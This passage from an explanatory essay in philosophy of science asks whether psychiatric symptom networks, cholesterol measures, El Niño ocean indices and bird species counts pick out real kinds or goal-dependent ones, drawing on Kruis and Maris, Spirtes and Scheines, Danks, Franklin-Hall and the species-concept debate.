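For any fixed θ, this has one factor for each symptom and none that involves both, so the symptoms are independent. θ is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that the model posits to explain what people do observe. Here one can think of it as the severity of a hidden disorder. A person with severity θ has each symptom with probability exp(θ)/(exp(θ) + exp(−θ)), which is 0.12 at θ = −1, 0.50 at θ = 0 and 0.88 at θ = 1. Among people with exactly the same severity, knowing who has insomnia would not help anyone guess who has fatigue. The symptoms go together in the whole sample only because severity varies. If it follows the distribution

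f(θ) ∝ exp(−θ²)(exp(θ) + exp(−θ))²,

averaging over it gives back the four probabilities exactly. (For other positive values of *s*, θ√(2*s*) replaces θ in the factors for the symptoms.)

The selection account starts with two unrelated symptoms. In an imagined population of 4,000, 1,000 people have both symptoms, 1,000 have neither, 1,000 have only the first, and 1,000 have only the second. Everyone with both symptoms or neither joins a study, but only 368 of every 1,000 people with just one symptom do, a proportion of exp(−1). The study then has 2,736 participants, of whom 2,000, or 73%, have both symptoms or neither.

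The same frequencies also arise under a more ordinary selection rule than one that favours people with both symptoms or neither. Suppose 27% of a population has insomnia and 27% has fatigue, independently, and a clinic's records include everyone with both symptoms and about 13.5% of everyone else. Each of the four symptom patterns then has the same probability in the records as in the Ising model.

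Kruis and Maris extend the argument to any number of symptoms. They arrange the couplings in a square table and add a constant along its diagonal. This doesn't change any probabilities, because a symptom always agrees with itself. If the constant is large enough, the couplings can be written as a sum of squares. One can then use Kac's identity to turn each square into a latent variable, or treat each square as a separate effect on who enters the sample.

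### What happens when someone intervenes

Suppose researchers give everyone insomnia by keeping them awake at night. If insomnia and fatigue cause each other with equal strength, the probability of fatigue will settle at 0.73. If a hidden disorder causes both symptoms, and lost sleep does not worsen the disorder, the probability of fatigue stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 in the population of 4,000, where the symptoms are unrelated.

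| | Symptoms cause each other | Hidden common cause | Selection into the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms agree in the sample | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fatigue among participants who happen to have insomnia | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fatigue after researchers cause insomnia in everyone | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 (whole population) |
| Symptoms agree in the whole population | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

The experiment does not distinguish the common cause from selection, but a survey of the whole population would. The timing of the experiment also matters, because if researchers caused insomnia before people could join the study and then looked only at those who joined, they would find fatigue in 73% of them even if the symptoms were unrelated. They would also need to cause fatigue and look for insomnia, because the causation might run only from insomnia to fatigue.

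Kruis and Maris conclude that there is one model, for which different fields have developed three interpretations. This is true of the probabilities, but the interpretations describe different mechanisms. In *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, van Bork and colleagues (2021) build on the psychologist Keith Markus's point that an equivalence proof is interesting only if the two models are not identical. In their example, treating a patient's insomnia with sleeping pills should relieve the other symptoms on the network account but not on the common-cause account. The accounts would differ even if the pills also happened to relieve the hidden disorder. On the common-cause account, the other symptoms would improve in proportion to how strongly each depends on the disorder, whereas on the network account they would improve according to how strongly each is connected to insomnia.

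The choice of account can matter even before anyone intervenes. Kruis and Maris imagine a personality questionnaire on which managers answer certain items differently from other people with the same overall score on a trait. On the common-cause account, the items are biased, and a careful test designer would drop them. On the network account, the model may be missing a variable. But if personality affects who becomes a manager, those items are informative, because they measure the traits employers look for.

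### Whether the equivalent models are plausible

An equivalent model always exists, but it may be too contrived to believe. Epskamp and colleagues give an example with three symptoms in a chain, which we can call insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration. Fatigue has a coupling of 0.5 with each of the other two, which aren't directly connected. Each symptom is absent slightly more often than present. The most likely patterns are having no symptoms (probability 0.35) and having all three (0.19). Insomnia and poor concentration are correlated only through fatigue, so they are independent among people who all have fatigue.

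A single hidden cause cannot produce this pattern unless fatigue is a perfect indicator of it. Kac's method needs two latent variables here. One makes all three symptoms more likely, while the other makes insomnia more likely and poor concentration less likely. Their strengths must balance exactly, or insomnia and poor concentration would be directly coupled. Psychiatrists are unlikely to propose such a pair of disorders, so Van Bork and colleagues recommend comparing models that people find plausible, such as a single common cause and a network with many missing connections. These are not equivalent, so even observational data can help choose between them.

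Their test relies on partial correlations, which measure how closely two symptoms go together once one has taken account of the others. Suppose three symptoms vary continuously and each has a correlation of 0.7 with a hidden cause. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The partial correlation of two symptoms given the third is

(0.49 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.33.

If three symptoms form a chain and neighbouring symptoms have a correlation of 0.7, the two ends have a correlation of 0.49, but their partial correlation, controlling for the middle symptom, is zero. A single common cause implies that every partial correlation lies strictly between zero and the ordinary correlation. Networks can break this rule. The test counts the partial correlations that differ in sign from the ordinary correlation or are larger in size, and compares how probable that count is under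 the best-fitting network and the best-fitting single-factor model.

In simulations with ten variables, the test recognised a network in 43% of cases with 200 participants, 83% with 500 and 94% with 2,000. When a single factor had produced the data, the test was right 80 to 90% of the time whatever the sample size. With five variables it was much less reliable, recognising a network in only 61% of cases even with 2,000 participants.

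Van Bork and colleagues also applied it to 414 people's answers to nine questions about procrastination, which earlier researchers had attributed to a single factor. The observed count had a probability of 0.246 under the network and 0.020 under the single factor, so the evidence favours the network over the single factor by about twelve to one. They got a similar result against a model with two factors, but a model with enough factors would match the network exactly. One can rule out that model only by already believing that procrastination has fewer hidden causes.

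Even if researchers agreed that there is a single hidden cause, they could still disagree about what it is like. In *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, Romeijn and Williamson (2018) consider a disorder that is either present or absent and has two symptoms, fear and loathing. Their model has five unknowns: how common the disorder is, and how common each symptom is with and without it. The data supply only three independent frequencies, so the model is not identifiable, meaning that the data do not fix its unknowns uniquely, however many people take part.

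At least two models of the disorder fit the frequencies from the insomnia example. In one, half the sample has the disorder, and fear and loathing each occur in 84% of those people and 16% of the others. In the other, everyone with the disorder has fear and nobody else does, while loathing occurs in 73% of people with the disorder and 27% of those without it. Both models imply that the symptoms agree with probability 0.73. The earlier model, in which severity varied continuously, fits the same frequencies, so the data do not even show whether the disorder is a category or a matter of degree.

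Romeijn and Williamson suggest using interventions here too. Suppose a drug halves the number of people with the disorder and does nothing else. In the first case, the rate of each symptom should fall from 50% to 33%. In the second, fear should fall to 25% and loathing only to 38%. They acknowledge that researchers must already know what the drug acts on to use this method.

### Evidence from trials and repeated measurements

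The most direct experiment would treat only one symptom of depression. Psychotherapy usually addresses several at once, so researchers have to work out afterwards which symptoms it acted on. *Symptom heterogeneity in students with mild to severe depression symptomatology* (2025) describes an earlier trial of online cognitive behavioural therapy for adults with mild to moderate depression. Compared with usual care, the therapy was directly related to larger improvements in four symptoms: poor concentration, feelings of guilt or worthlessness, fatigue and sleep problems. Improvements in these were in turn related to improvements in the other five, including low mood and suicidal thoughts.

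This result would be expected if the therapy acted on a few symptoms and its benefits spread through a network. But the trial randomised the therapy, not the improvements in sleep or concentration. The evidence that these improvements relieved the other symptoms therefore depends on correlations between symptoms, which a common cause could also produce. The analysis might also have missed a small direct effect of the therapy on the other five symptoms.

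Another approach is to test whether a treatment's effects fit a single cause. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2022) uses the fact that if a treatment works only through one underlying factor, its effect on each symptom must be proportional to how strongly that symptom depends on the factor. If sleep depends on it twice as strongly as appetite does, the treatment must improve sleep by twice as much. Other differences between groups of people must follow the same proportions. A clear violation would be evidence that the factor is not the only route to the symptoms, but it would not establish that the symptoms cause each other, because a treatment such as a sedative might act on sleep directly.

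Researchers have also measured symptoms repeatedly to see which change first. *Dynamics of depression symptoms in adolescents during three types of psychotherapy* (2025) analysed data from the IMPACT trial, in which adolescents with depression received one of three therapies. Insomnia, fatigue and suicidal thoughts predicted other symptoms later on, but earlier symptoms did not predict suicidal thoughts. The symptom networks also differed between the three therapies, which may mean that the therapies work in partly different ways.

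The order in which symptoms appear is useful evidence because a later symptom cannot have caused an earlier one, but it does not rule out a common cause. A worsening disorder might disturb sleep within days and mood only after weeks, in which case insomnia would predict low mood without causing it. These findings are a good reason to run trials that target sleep, but they cannot replace those trials.

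Another difficulty is that a pattern found in a group may not hold for each person in it. People who sleep badly may be more tired than people who sleep well, even if one bad night makes little difference to a particular patient. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, stress the need for long series of measurements on individuals. They regard latent variables and networks as complementary statistical tools, and distinguish both from theories of how a disorder works. Insomnia may also maintain one person's depression while a common cause produces another's.

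### Diagnosing people with several schemes at once

Psychiatrists have to make diagnoses before anyone settles these questions. Most use the categories in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Since its third edition in 1980, the DSM has defined disorders by lists of symptoms and mostly avoided taking a position on their causes. Szarpak, Rybczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond DSM Categories*, credit this approach with making diagnoses more reliable and giving clinicians a common language. They object that researchers then treated the categories as natural and looked for the biology behind them, even though the categories were not based on biology.

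The boundaries of the categories are a particular problem. A diagnosis of major depression requires five symptoms out of nine, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Robert Spitzer led the work on the third edition of the DSM. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Dr Aftab recalls him explaining that four symptoms had seemed too few and six too many. About 40% of patients also qualify for more than one diagnosis, according to *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* (Farías Venegas, Varela Espinoza and colleagues, 2025).

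The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of researchers began in 2015, replaces diagnostic categories with dimensions. Its developers group symptoms by how they vary together. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, which combine into larger groups and then into six broad spectra. A general factor at the top covers what all mental disorders share. A patient gets a profile of scores instead of several diagnoses.

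McGorry and colleagues, who include some of HiTOP's developers, report that HiTOP is more reliable than the traditional categories and predicts more. They also note that symptoms which vary together may not respond to the same treatment. A category or dimension can predict well and still be a poor guide to choosing interventions. Farías Venegas and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that using HiTOP improves patients' outcomes.

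The equivalence proofs raise a more basic difficulty for HiTOP, because symptoms that cause each other can vary together just as symptoms with a common cause do. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Readings from several thermometers rise and fall together because temperature causes them. An economic index also summarises figures that move together, but it does not cause them. HiTOP's dimensions could be causes, like temperature, or only summaries, like an index. The difference matters little for describing patients, but it matters to a drug company looking for a single target.

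The US National Institute of Mental Health set up the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) in 2009 as a framework for research. It does not supply diagnoses. It starts from functions of the mind and brain, such as responses to threat and reward, and researchers study each function across the whole range from normal to abnormal, using evidence from genes, brain circuits, behaviour and self-reports. McGorry and colleagues cite critics who consider RDoC a restatement of older ideas in biological psychiatry, with little clinical use so far. Szarpak and colleagues value that it lets researchers ignore diagnostic boundaries, but point out that a function that is easy to study need not correspond to a disease.

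Clinicians who use HiTOP still need the older categories, because they often have to submit an ICD code to get paid. HiTOP's crosswalk suggests ICD codes for the elements of its model. Its compilers warn that the two systems do not correspond one to one, that nobody has validated the crosswalk, and that the suggestions rest on clinicians' opinions. For billing, HiTOP recommends the "unspecified" code that every ICD grouping contains.

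Such a code satisfies the insurer but loses most of the profile. Two patients with quite different scores may get the same code, so nobody could recover their scores from it. The crosswalk therefore works in only one direction, unlike the translations between points and lines. It is also much looser than a formal alignment of two classifications, which states exactly how their categories overlap.

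### The roadmap of January 2026

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association proposed combining several kinds of description in a single manual. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announces five papers by its planning committee and describes a four-part assessment: contextual factors, such as income and daily functioning; biological factors; diagnoses, which can be broad or specific; and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The committee also suggests changing "Statistical" in the manual's name to "Scientific". Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM* (2026) reports that committee members at a press conference described a "living" manual with regular updates but could not say when it would appear.

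Aftab describes the committee's example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. Under the proposal, a clinician would record these diagnoses and their severity, along with the patient's low income, risk of losing their job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome and overactive amygdala on a brain scan. The clinician would also record anxiety as a symptom that cuts across the diagnoses.

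The biological part would be nearly empty at first. The committee acknowledges that, apart from recent tests for Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. One candidate is a blood test for inflammation. About 27% of patients with depression have raised levels of inflammation, and these patients seem to respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the usual ones.

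Aftab welcomes much of the plan but calls it an inexcusable oversight that no part covers psychological factors such as personality traits. He wants the manual to explain its thresholds and to include HiTOP in an appendix. A later article in Psychiatric Times (July 2026) argues that the committee largely overlooks whether the diagnoses are valid, a question it should address before any reorganisation.

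The committee accepts that its categories are not natural kinds and defends them as practical tools. It argues that doctors have to choose among a limited number of treatments even where symptoms vary by degree. Aftab thinks that several legitimate classifications already coexist, which is a form of pluralism about kinds. McGorry and colleagues suggest developing the DSM's rivals together for different purposes, since none is yet fit to replace it.

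The demand for valid diagnoses is reasonable, but what would meet it depends on which account of depression is correct. On the common-cause account, a valid diagnosis identifies the hidden disorder. On the network account, there may be no such disorder, but the diagnosis could still identify something real. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* (Guyon, Falissard and Kop, 2017) describes depression as a stable state that a person's symptoms settle into and do not easily leave. A clinician could recognise that state from a list of symptoms, but to treat it, the clinician would also want to know which symptoms keep the others going. None of the four parts of the proposed assessment is designed to record that.

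## Cholesterol and ocean regions: categories for predicting and for intervening

Like a psychiatric dimension, a person's total cholesterol can predict illness well and still be a poor guide to treatment. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with a hypothetical story in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with low-cholesterol diets give conflicting results.

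A small model shows how total cholesterol can predict well all the same. Let *L* and *H* be a person's LDL and HDL, measured from the average, and suppose they vary independently with variances 9 and 1. Let the risk of heart disease be *R* = *L* − *H*, and let total cholesterol be *T* = *L* + *H*. Both *R* and *T* then have a variance of 10, and their covariance is 9 − 1 = 8, so their correlation is

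8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8.

People whose total is 10 units above average have, on average, a risk 8 units above average. But raising *T* by 10 has no definite effect on risk. Raising *L* by 10 increases the risk by 10, raising *H* by 10 reduces it by 10, and raising each by 5 leaves it unchanged.

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of total cholesterol ambiguous because the total does not determine the levels of HDL and LDL, the underlying causes. In their numerical example, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, 20% of people have high HDL, 40% have high LDL, and the two levels are independent.

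| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people who happen to have medium total cholesterol, 61% get heart disease. If a drug gives everyone a medium total, the rate will be 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol the drug leaves high. The rate in the whole population is 48%, so the drug could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. A randomised trial would produce a single figure for the drug it tested, but would not show that another drug could reach the same total with the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range of possible effects, to assign probabilities to the different ways of changing the total, or to answer "can't tell".

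Ambiguity also causes trouble for researchers who infer causes from observational data. In the example, high HDL raises the chance of a second disease from 20% to 90%, and LDL contributes to a third. The second and third diseases are independent, but both are related to total cholesterol. A standard method that assumes unambiguous manipulations would give the result that changing total cholesterol affects neither disease. If the method allows for ambiguity, it can't determine whether there is an effect.

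### Why the finer scheme wins for cholesterol

The scheme with LDL (*L*) and HDL (*H*) refines the scheme with only total cholesterol (*T*). The finer scheme is better for intervening, because raising *L* by 10 has a definite effect. It is also better for predicting. In the small model, *L* and *H* together determine the risk exactly, while *T* leaves 36% of the variance in risk unexplained and *L* alone leaves 10%.

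The finer scheme, which divides people by LDL and HDL instead of total cholesterol, is therefore better for both predicting and intervening, unless the cost of testing matters. A clinic that can afford only a total cholesterol test should use it, because a correlation of 0.8 is much better than nothing. But the clinic's budget gives no reason to think that the two schemes are rivals in the way that sorting laundry by owner and sorting it by colour are.

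Sometimes the coarser category, total cholesterol, is good enough for intervening. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that the chance of heart disease is 10% with a low total, 30% with a medium one and 80% with a high one, whatever the total consists of. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on the second disease, which depends on HDL alone, so a category can be suitable for intervening to change one outcome but not another. The example also requires two different mixtures of cholesterol to carry exactly the same risk. Causal researchers usually assume that such coincidences do not happen, so Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption.

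### Danks's argument from goals

A stronger claim is that two schemes can each be best for a different scientific goal, with no finer scheme that is best for both. The philosopher David Danks defends a version of it (Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*). His argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot directly know which higher-level objects the world contains. They have to rely on their best scientific theories.
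2. Which theory is best depends partly on the goal, such as predicting what will happen or predicting the effects of interventions.
3. One theory of a domain may therefore be best for one reasonable scientific goal, and another theory for another.
4. These theories may posit objects that cannot belong to a single scheme.

Danks concludes that what science gives us reason to believe in can vary with our goals. Like John Dupré, who defends pluralism about biological species, Danks accepts several schemes at once. But he thinks our lack of direct access to the objects is enough to support this pluralism, whatever view we take of our mental limits, values or society.

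Some philosophers would reject the first step, because successful theories, such as caloric theory, have posited things that do not exist. Danks replies that these critics have already given up the idea that science aims purely at truth, so they should readily accept that it has several goals. He admits that his argument may not persuade people who think that every higher-level object is nothing more than the sum of its parts. He also sets aside fundamental physics, where Sider and others think there are different ways to find the world's privileged structure.

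Danks concedes that the second step depends on keeping the goals separate. A single score that weighted each goal would give a single best theory, barring an exact tie. Suppose scheme A scores 9 for prediction and 3 for intervention, while scheme B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If prediction counts three times as much as intervention, A wins by 7.5 to 5.75. Danks knows of no concrete proposal for such weights or good grounds for choosing them, and he expects that they would vary between fields. This seems right, so the concession does little to weaken his argument, because choosing the weights is another way of choosing goals and the best scheme still depends on that choice.

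### Simulations with constructed variables

To show that such conflicts occur, Danks first turns to simulations from Fancsali's 2013 dissertation, *Constructing variables that support causal inference*. A constructed variable is one that researchers compute from their raw measurements, as one computes *T* from *L* and *H*. The task is to find the constructed variables that best predict some target, either from what researchers observe or after they intervene. The two versions of the task led to incompatible sets of variables, whether the aim was to predict how large the target would be after an intervention or how much it would change.

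The obvious reply is that the raw measurements are a finer scheme and should serve both prediction and intervention. Danks counts them among the candidates, since a constructed variable can be a copy of a raw one. That makes the comparison fair, but it does not explain how a coarser scheme could do better, because nothing researchers compute from their measurements can contain more information about the target than the measurements do.

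One possible explanation is a shortage of data. In the cholesterol model, suppose that a patient's outcome is *L* − *H* plus the effects of many other influences, whose combined variance is 100, and that everything is normally distributed. A researcher who estimates separate effects for *L* and *H* from 20 patients will predict new cases with an average squared error of about 112. Estimating only the effect of *T* lowers the error to about 109, because there is one fewer number to estimate. With 200 patients, the finer scheme does better, with an error of about 101 compared with 104.

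A coarser scheme may also be better for interventions if nobody can change the raw measurements individually, or if changing them does not change what matters. Holding a match under one of five thermometers in a room changes its reading but does not warm the room. The average of the five readings is a constructed variable, and it more closely represents what a heater changes, the temperature of the room.

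The first explanation, a shortage of data, supports only a modest pluralism. It fits Danks's description of his view, since a shortage of data is neither a defect of our minds nor a matter of values. But the shortage is temporary, and a researcher who has measured *L* and *H* can always add them up until there are data from more patients. The second explanation would still apply with more data, but it supports the different conclusion that the raw measurements never fully described the causes. A still finer scheme that included the movement of heat through the room might work for both predicting and intervening.

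### Dividing up the ocean

Danks's other case comes from climate science, where researchers have to choose which regions of the ocean to recognise. A climate index reduces a region's behaviour to a single series of numbers, such as how far its average surface temperature is from normal each month. Several of the best-known indices track El Niño, a warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that scientists have linked to droughts in Australia and heavy rain in South America.

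Some of the regions overlap. Niño 3 stretches along the equator from 90° to 150° west and Niño 3.4 from 120° to 170° west, so half of Niño 3 lies inside Niño 3.4. Niño 1+2 is off the coast of Peru, and Niño 4 begins at the western edge of Niño 3. *Discovery of Climate Indices using Clustering* (Steinbach, Tan and colleagues, 2003) reports a correlation of 0.94 between Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, so either accounts for 89% of the variance of the other. The correlation between Niño 1+2 and Niño 4 is only 0.49, so either accounts for 24% of the other's variance.

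Steinbach and colleagues looked for regions automatically by grouping points of the ocean that had behaved alike over 41 years. They used the average of each group as a candidate index. This recovered most of the major indices that scientists already knew, along with variants that might predict the climate of some land areas better. So even for prediction alone, the best region may depend on which land area's climate we want to predict.

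Intervention is harder to study here because, as Danks points out, nobody can directly raise or lower an ocean index. Scientists have to infer what an intervention would do from observations and assumptions about how causal relationships appear in data. A region that is good for forecasting may be a poor choice for predicting the effects of an intervention. For example, its temperature might rise before the rain in Australia only because both respond to winds elsewhere.

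Niño 3 and Niño 3.4 are both patches of water, and both exist. A realist about ocean regions would claim further that the ocean is divided into certain regions, each of which behaves as a unit. The two conflict only under that kind of claim, because no such division can include both.

The finer scheme is the grid on which scientists record temperatures. Steinbach and colleagues used a grid of one degree by one degree, which has roughly 40,000 cells of ocean, with 492 monthly values for each cell. If a forecaster's formula has a separate coefficient for every cell, infinitely many sets of coefficients will fit those 492 months perfectly but give different forecasts for the next month. It would take more than 3,000 years of records to have as many months as cells. Forecasters can use statistical methods to choose among the formulas, but these methods favour some combinations of cells over others,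 which brings back something much like regions. The grid also doesn't help much in thinking about interventions, since nobody could warm one cell of the ocean and keep its neighbours as they were.

The reply therefore seems not to apply to the ocean case when someone works from records alone, but it may apply when they can use a physical simulation. A simulation can use a fine grid both to forecast and to calculate the effects of warming some part of the sea, because the laws of fluid motion supply what the records lack. If the simulation were good enough, the regions would be convenient summaries of its output, much as total cholesterol is a summary of LDL and HDL.

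Climate research also provides an example of the single score that Danks discusses. Steinbach and colleagues scored each candidate index by the average absolute value of its correlation with temperature at every point on land, weighted by area. Different weights can change the ranking. Suppose one index has a correlation of 0.6 with temperature in a fertile fifth of the land and 0.2 elsewhere, and another has a correlation of 0.3 everywhere. Weighted by area, the second scores higher, at 0.30 to 0.28. If 60% of the world's people live in the fertile fifth, weighting by population ranks the first higher, at 0.44 to 0.30.

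### Kinds that suit many different inquirers

Even if no map of the ocean is best for everyone, some may be good for nearly everyone. Franklin-Hall builds an account of natural kinds on this idea in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*.

The account is a response to a problem for realism about kinds. Realists usually learn which kinds there are from the categories of successful sciences, but scientists' interests influence those categories. Franklin-Hall cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had been more interested in the speed of reactions, they might have defined the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. If the world's own kinds have nothing to do with our interests, it would be remarkably lucky if our interests had led us to them. Realists might answer that failed predictions would have corrected any mistake. Franklin-Hall replies that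 scientists with other interests would have predicted the things they cared about just as well.

Defining natural kinds instead as whatever categories serve our purposes makes them depend too much on us. If people had wanted only to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four things would have been a natural kind.

Franklin-Hall proposes that a natural kind must serve us well and also serve most "neighbouring agents", inquirers with somewhat different aims and abilities. Such categories are bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them. They are fairly common for two reasons. Properties tend to cluster, so inquirers interested in different properties often arrive at the same groups. Some things also have many uses. Neurons, for example, help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so people who study either animal will want the category. Natural kinds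 still depend partly on us, because we decide how different an inquirer can be and still count as a neighbour, but small changes in our interests would not alter them.

El Niño does well on this test. The water temperature off Peru is related to temperatures on land as far away as Africa and South-East Asia, so forecasters in many places can use an index of the warming. The automatic search also recovered the indices that earlier scientists had found by other methods. This is only weak evidence that different inquirers would converge on them, because the searchers had much the same purpose as the earlier scientists.

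The exact boundaries do less well on this test. Forecasters who use Niño 3 would lose little by switching to Niño 3.4, so different inquirers have little reason to settle on Niño 3's boundary at 150° west. The test also gives no way to choose between the two regions, since a category only has to serve most inquirers well, not best, and both may do that.

Franklin-Hall accepts that this account is not realist. In *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty argues that philosophers who make human interests central to kinds cannot be realists about kinds in the traditional sense, which he defines as holding that the categories exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. Conventionalists hold that the categories exist only because people think of things that way. Both sides agree that good categories let us infer successfully from some cases to others. Realists explain this success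 by the categories' match with divisions in nature, and conventionalists by their fit with our purposes. Chakravartty thinks that many recent accounts rely on the conventionalist explanation but are still called realist. He argues that stretching realism to cover them, which he calls hyperrealism, also fails.

A realist could object that usefulness is often objective. The region whose temperature best predicts Australian rainfall would still be that region if nobody had ever looked for it. The relation between warm water and rain is indeed independent of us, but nothing about the ocean makes Australian rainfall the thing to predict, so the region's special status comes from us. Chakravartty leaves room for this distinction, because he thinks that realism about what lies beneath our talk of kinds may be defensible. A climate scientist could be a realist about temperatures and currents but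 treat Niño 3.4 as a convention. Danks could probably accept this too, since he requires only that the objects of the best theories have some sort of reality and leaves open which sort.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, is more willing to judge frameworks by their usefulness. Massimi and McCoy, who edited *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), describe his pragmatism as the view that knowledge serves practical, goal-directed action. It treats science as a human activity with a history, and knowledge as a product of that activity. On this approach, several frameworks for one domain can be legitimate as long as each is useful. Niño 3, Niño 3.4 and total cholesterol all easily meet that standard.

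Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, objects that this test accepts too many schemes, because a scheme may predict well even when it lacks something its users haven't noticed. Sticker instead proposes "constrained pluralism", which applies when people describe a system more coarsely than the theory of its detailed workings does. Several coarse descriptions are legitimate if the detailed theory favours none of them and each meets three conditions.

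Sticker explains the conditions using the total of two dice. Partition specifies which detailed states count as the same, here all throws with the same total. Magnitude is how large a range of detailed states each description covers. For example, a total of seven covers six combinations, while a total of two covers one. Closure is a rule that selects some of these states or weights them. If every combination has the same weight, seven is six times as likely as two.

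The conditions explain neatly what went wrong with total cholesterol. A medium total covers two detailed states. In the population as a whole, 27% of people with a medium total have high HDL and 73% have high LDL, and these weights give the observed rate of heart disease:

0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 80% ≈ 61%.

A drug changes those weights, perhaps to 100% and 0%. The total is therefore a complete scheme for predicting, but incomplete for intervening until someone specifies how the drug works. Chang's test could give the same result, but only if the person applying it specifies each time what the scheme should be useful for.

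Ocean indices are ambiguous in much the same way. A reading of one degree above normal in Niño 3.4 could mean that the whole region is one degree warmer, or that the eastern half is two degrees warmer and the western half is normal. Past records show how often each pattern occurs, which is enough for forecasting as long as the ocean keeps behaving as it did. Climate change may alter those frequencies, and an index could then stop being useful even though its definition hadn't changed. The records don't show how likely each pattern would be if a hypothetical intervention warmed the region by one degree. Constrained pluralism would therefore permit both Niño 3 and Niño 3.4 for forecasting, but neither for calculating the effects of warming the water unless someone specified where the heat goes.

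These three conditions cannot replace the test of usefulness on their own, although Sticker intends them to. An "ocean region" made up of every seventh grid cell seems to meet all three, yet hardly anyone would want it. One can state exactly which temperature patterns give it the same average, measure how wide a range of patterns that is, and take the weights from past records. Sticker also expects a Partition to fit some explanatory demand, which excludes this region, but that requirement is very close to Chang's.

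## How many species of birds there are

Birds of different species usually look different, sound different and don't interbreed, so bird species seem more likely than ocean regions to be divisions that exist regardless of what anyone wants to predict. Ornithologists' counts have still varied widely. Between 1899 and 1909, Richard Bowdler Sharpe, a curator at the British Museum, listed 18,939 species. In 1946, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr put the total at 8,616. Hardly any of the roughly 10,000 species dropped from the count had died out. Taxonomists, the biologists who classify living things, had reclassified most of them as subspecies, which are local varieties within a species. Today's standard list has a little over 11,000 species.

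### Two definitions of a species

Under the biological species concept, which Mayr championed, two populations of birds belong to one species if their members breed with each other in the wild, or would if they met. They belong to different species if something keeps them from mixing, such as songs that attract only mates from the same population, or hybrids that rarely survive.

The diagnostic concept, also called the phylogenetic or evolutionary concept, instead defines a species as the smallest group that can be reliably distinguished from others by some feature, even if its members could breed with outsiders. The distinguishing feature is evidence that the group has been evolving separately.

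Marsh wrens are an easy case for both concepts because the eastern and western kinds have stayed distinct despite ample opportunity to merge. Infobae's *Durante décadas fue considerada mexicana, pero un estudio genético cambió su identidad* (2026), which quotes Terry Chesser, chair of the American Ornithological Society's classification committee, reports that the two kinds nest near each other in southern Saskatchewan but sing different songs. A few birds sing both, and genetic evidence suggests strong selection against hybrids.

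The great egret, a tall white heron that lives in both the Americas and the Old World, is harder to classify. The biological concept depends on whether American and Old World egrets interbreed, but they nest on different continents and have no chance to. Taxonomists must guess from their courtship signals whether they would. Birdfolio's *American Egret* (2026) describes the differences. In the breeding season, an Old World egret's bill turns completely black, while an American egret's stays yellow on the lower half. Their breeding plumes also differ, and in flight American birds croak and Old World birds rattle. These differences might or might not keep the two from mating if they met.

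The diagnostic concept requires no guess. The populations live apart and differ consistently, so they are at least two species. There may be more, because the ornithologists who proposed the split disagreed about whether to separate the Asian birds too, and nobody had sampled DNA from the African ones. Their proposal, in the AOS Classification Committee's *Proposal Set 2026-A* (2026), is to treat the egret as "two or more species".

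The two concepts conflict outright when distinct populations meet along a narrow strip and interbreed there.

| Two populations that ... | Biological concept | Diagnostic concept |
|---|---|---|
| share marshes but rarely interbreed | Two species | Two species |
| differ consistently and live on separate continents | One or two, depending on whether they would interbreed | Two species |
| differ consistently but interbreed freely where they meet | One species | Two species |
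| shade gradually into each other | One species | One species |

### An estimate of 18,043

Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?*, estimated how many bird species the diagnostic concept would yield worldwide. They drew 200 species at random from a list of 9,159 biological species and examined museum specimens of each, mostly at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. They compared birds of the same age and sex, and counted a population as a separate species if it differed from the others in some qualitative way, such as plumage pattern, and either lived apart from them or met them only in a narrow zone. Differences in size or shade alone did not count.

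Of the 200 biological species, 59% contained a single diagnostic species and 41% contained two or more, with a maximum of 11. The average was 1.97, which gives

1.97 × 9,159 ≈ 18,043.

To find out how much this figure depended on which birds happened to be sampled, they drew 1,000 new samples from their 200 results, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470.

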